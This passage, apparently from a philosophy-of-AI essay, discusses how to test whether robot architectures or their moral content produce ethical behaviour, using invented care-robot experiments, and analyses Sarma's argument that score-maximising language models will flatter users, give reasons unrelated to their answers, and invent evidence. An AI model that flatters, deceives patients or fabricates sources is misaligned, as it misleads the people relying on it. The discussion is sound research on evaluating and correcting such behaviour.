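An ablation can show whether the named component is responsible for the agent's ethical behaviour, but simply removing it can mislead. A robot may fail only because another part is waiting for a message from the missing component. If the component is a module that reviews plans, it is better to replace it with one that approves everything. The experimenter should also readjust the remaining settings, since the designers chose them to work with the full system. The method in Lane and Gobet's *Developing and Evaluating Cognitive Architectures with Behavioural Tests* (2007) could help. It uses behavioural tests to identify which parts of an implementation are critical to the theory, and a program to find the parameter values that best fit observed behaviour.

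Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, present a design whose ethical content is easy to swap. They let an operator tune a robot's character because ethical requirements differ from place to place. They showed how tuning changes the robot's behavior in a simulated home for an elderly resident, and they consulted ethicists to identify shortcomings in its responses. Tuning helps a product suit many homes, but the more a robot's conduct changes with its settings, the less of that conduct an engineer can credit to the fixed architecture.

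Vanderelst and Winfield argued more generally from their one-line swap that people can always misuse the abilities an ethical robot needs, such as predicting what someone will do. In principle, a robot that predicts people well, and that nobody can turn against them by changing its values, would falsify this claim. They also considered making robots verify their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. Such a check would protect good content from tampering, but it would not make that content unnecessary.

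An experimenter can test the proposed system and a baseline, each with and without moral content, which gives four conditions. In an invented example, testers give a new care robot and an ordinary planner the same 1,000 refusals, once with a set of moral rules and once without, and count how often each system breaks an agreed norm in each condition.

| Design | With moral content | Without moral content | Reduction from the content |
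|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture | 4% | 38% | 34 points |
| Baseline | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| Advantage of the new architecture | 1 point | 2 points | |

The designers could truthfully announce that their robot breaks norms in 4% of cases, while an ordinary planner without moral rules does so in 40%. The rules account for at least 94% of that 36-point difference, whether they are added before or after the architecture is changed. Adding the rules to the ordinary planner first lowers the rate by 35 points, and then changing the architecture lowers it by one more. Changing the architecture first lowers the rate by 2 points, and then adding the rules lowers it by 34.

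The remaining 1-point advantage may be due to chance. With 1,000 cases in each condition, and treating the two sets of results as independent, its 95% confidence interval is about −0.8 to 2.8 points. The testers would need about 6,700 cases for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 4% and 5%. Such a difference could still be worth having, since it would mean a fifth fewer broken norms. But the designers had agreed that an advantage under 3 points would count against their claim, so the claim failed by their own standard.

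Other results would have supported built-in ethics:

| Invented result | New, with content | New, without | Baseline, with content | Baseline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The architecture applies the rules better | 4% | 38% | 20% | 40% |
| The architecture prevents harm without the rules | 4% | 8% | 5% | 40% |

In the first row, neither design behaves well without moral rules, but the new one improves much more when given them. This would support the modest claim that the architecture helps an agent act on good values. Scheutz's argument for integration gives a reason to expect this kind of result, since an integrated robot should notice when a rule applies. If replacing the module that reviews plans then raised the rate from 4% to about 20%, the designers would also have evidence that they had named the right component.

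The second row would support a stronger claim, because the new robot rarely breaks norms even without the rules. Before accepting that claim, testers would have to look for moral content elsewhere in the robot, such as in a detector that gives priority to emergencies, as in CareBot, or in a language model trained on millions of pages about how to treat the sick. In the second row, there is also almost no difference between the two designs when both have the rules, so the architecture would mainly serve as a safeguard when the rules are missing.

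Swapping in bad content would provide a further test. The experimenter could tell both robots to get every tablet swallowed by any means. If the planner bullied or deceived patients in 90% of refusals and the new robot did so in 30%, something in the new design would be limiting the instruction's effect. The experimenter would then have to check that the new robot still accepts good corrections, because a design that ignores all new instructions would also pass this test.

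### Claims that no experiment can settle

Some claims about architecture and ethics are not predictions about behaviour. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that systems based on optimisation, including today's main language models, can never be norm-responsive, meaning governed by norms in what they do. The argument concerns models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

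The argument has five main steps, and they are different kinds of claim.

| Step | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Norms govern a system only if it treats some acts as forbidden whatever the gain, and halts when it is about to cross such a boundary. | A definition |
| The alarm that halts it cannot depend on reasoning, because faulty reasoning would need another monitor, and so on without end. | A philosophical argument |
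| Everything that a language model of this kind does is determined by maximising one score. | A factual claim about how the models work |
| A system that only maximises one score cannot treat any boundary as absolute. | Mathematics, once "absolute" has a precise meaning |
| Such models will therefore flatter users, give reasons that did not produce their answers, and assert things without evidence, and training cannot cure this. | A prediction |

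No experiment can refute Sarma's definition. Sarma calls the argument "constitutive rather than empirical" and holds that observers can show that an agent lacks an alarm that interrupts its weighing of reasons, but can never conclusively show that it has one. Sarma counts a model that behaves exactly like a responsible agent as imitating one, and says that people who flatter or deceive have failed to use a capacity they still possess. Behaviour therefore can't decide either case, much as it can't refute the free energy principle. Readers can still ask whether the definition is a good one. Many people would say that a norm governs a nurse who always respects patients' refusals after weighing the reasons, even if no alarm interrupts the weighing.

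The second step is open to ordinary philosophical criticism. Sarma compares the alarm to a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its software hangs. But a circuit can also fail, so avoiding reasoning doesn't make a monitor infallible. If a monitor only has to be reliable enough, a separate reasoning process might do, without requiring an endless series of monitors.

The factual step is weaker than it looks, because knowing that training adjusts a model to get higher scores doesn't settle what kind of mechanism the training produces. Sarma makes the same point about people. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet it produced minds that work by their own logic and don't constantly calculate how many descendants they will have. Researchers who study models' internal workings would have to investigate whether training can likewise produce a mechanism that stops a model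 regardless of the score.

For the mathematical step, Sarma imagines a model that gets 100 points for accuracy and will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. But if satisfaction is capped at 50 points, the model never makes that trade, even though it maximises a single score. Risk makes Sarma's case stronger. A 5% chance of being inaccurate lowers the model's expected score by only 5 points, so it would take that risk for 6 points of satisfaction. The model will therefore still risk crossing the boundary if it gains enough satisfaction. However, nurses also accept small risks of breaking a serious rule whenever they act on a refusal they might have misheard.

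The argument doesn't apply equally to the four families of designs. Sarma explicitly rules out suspensions that come from minimising expected free energy, so an active-inference agent would not qualify. Soar and LIDA do not maximise one score at every step. Sarma treats a system that combines optimisation with other components as an open design question, and regards a hard-coded prohibition or a separate filter as managing the system from outside. By that standard, norms did not govern the patrol robot that stayed where it was, even though it had a rule.

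Evidence matters most for Sarma's prediction that a model trained to stop inventing legal citations will then inevitably invent medical or financial information. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model to admit when it can't find a legal source, leave another unchanged, and ask both for the evidence behind 1,000 drug doses. They would have to agree beforehand on how large an improvement would count against the prediction. Otherwise, a single invented source could be taken as proof of "inevitably." If the trained copy invented medical sources in 2% of its answers and the other in 20%, the training would have carried over to a new field. Sarma could still say that the model was not an agent, but would have to give up the claim that training only moves the problem elsewhere.
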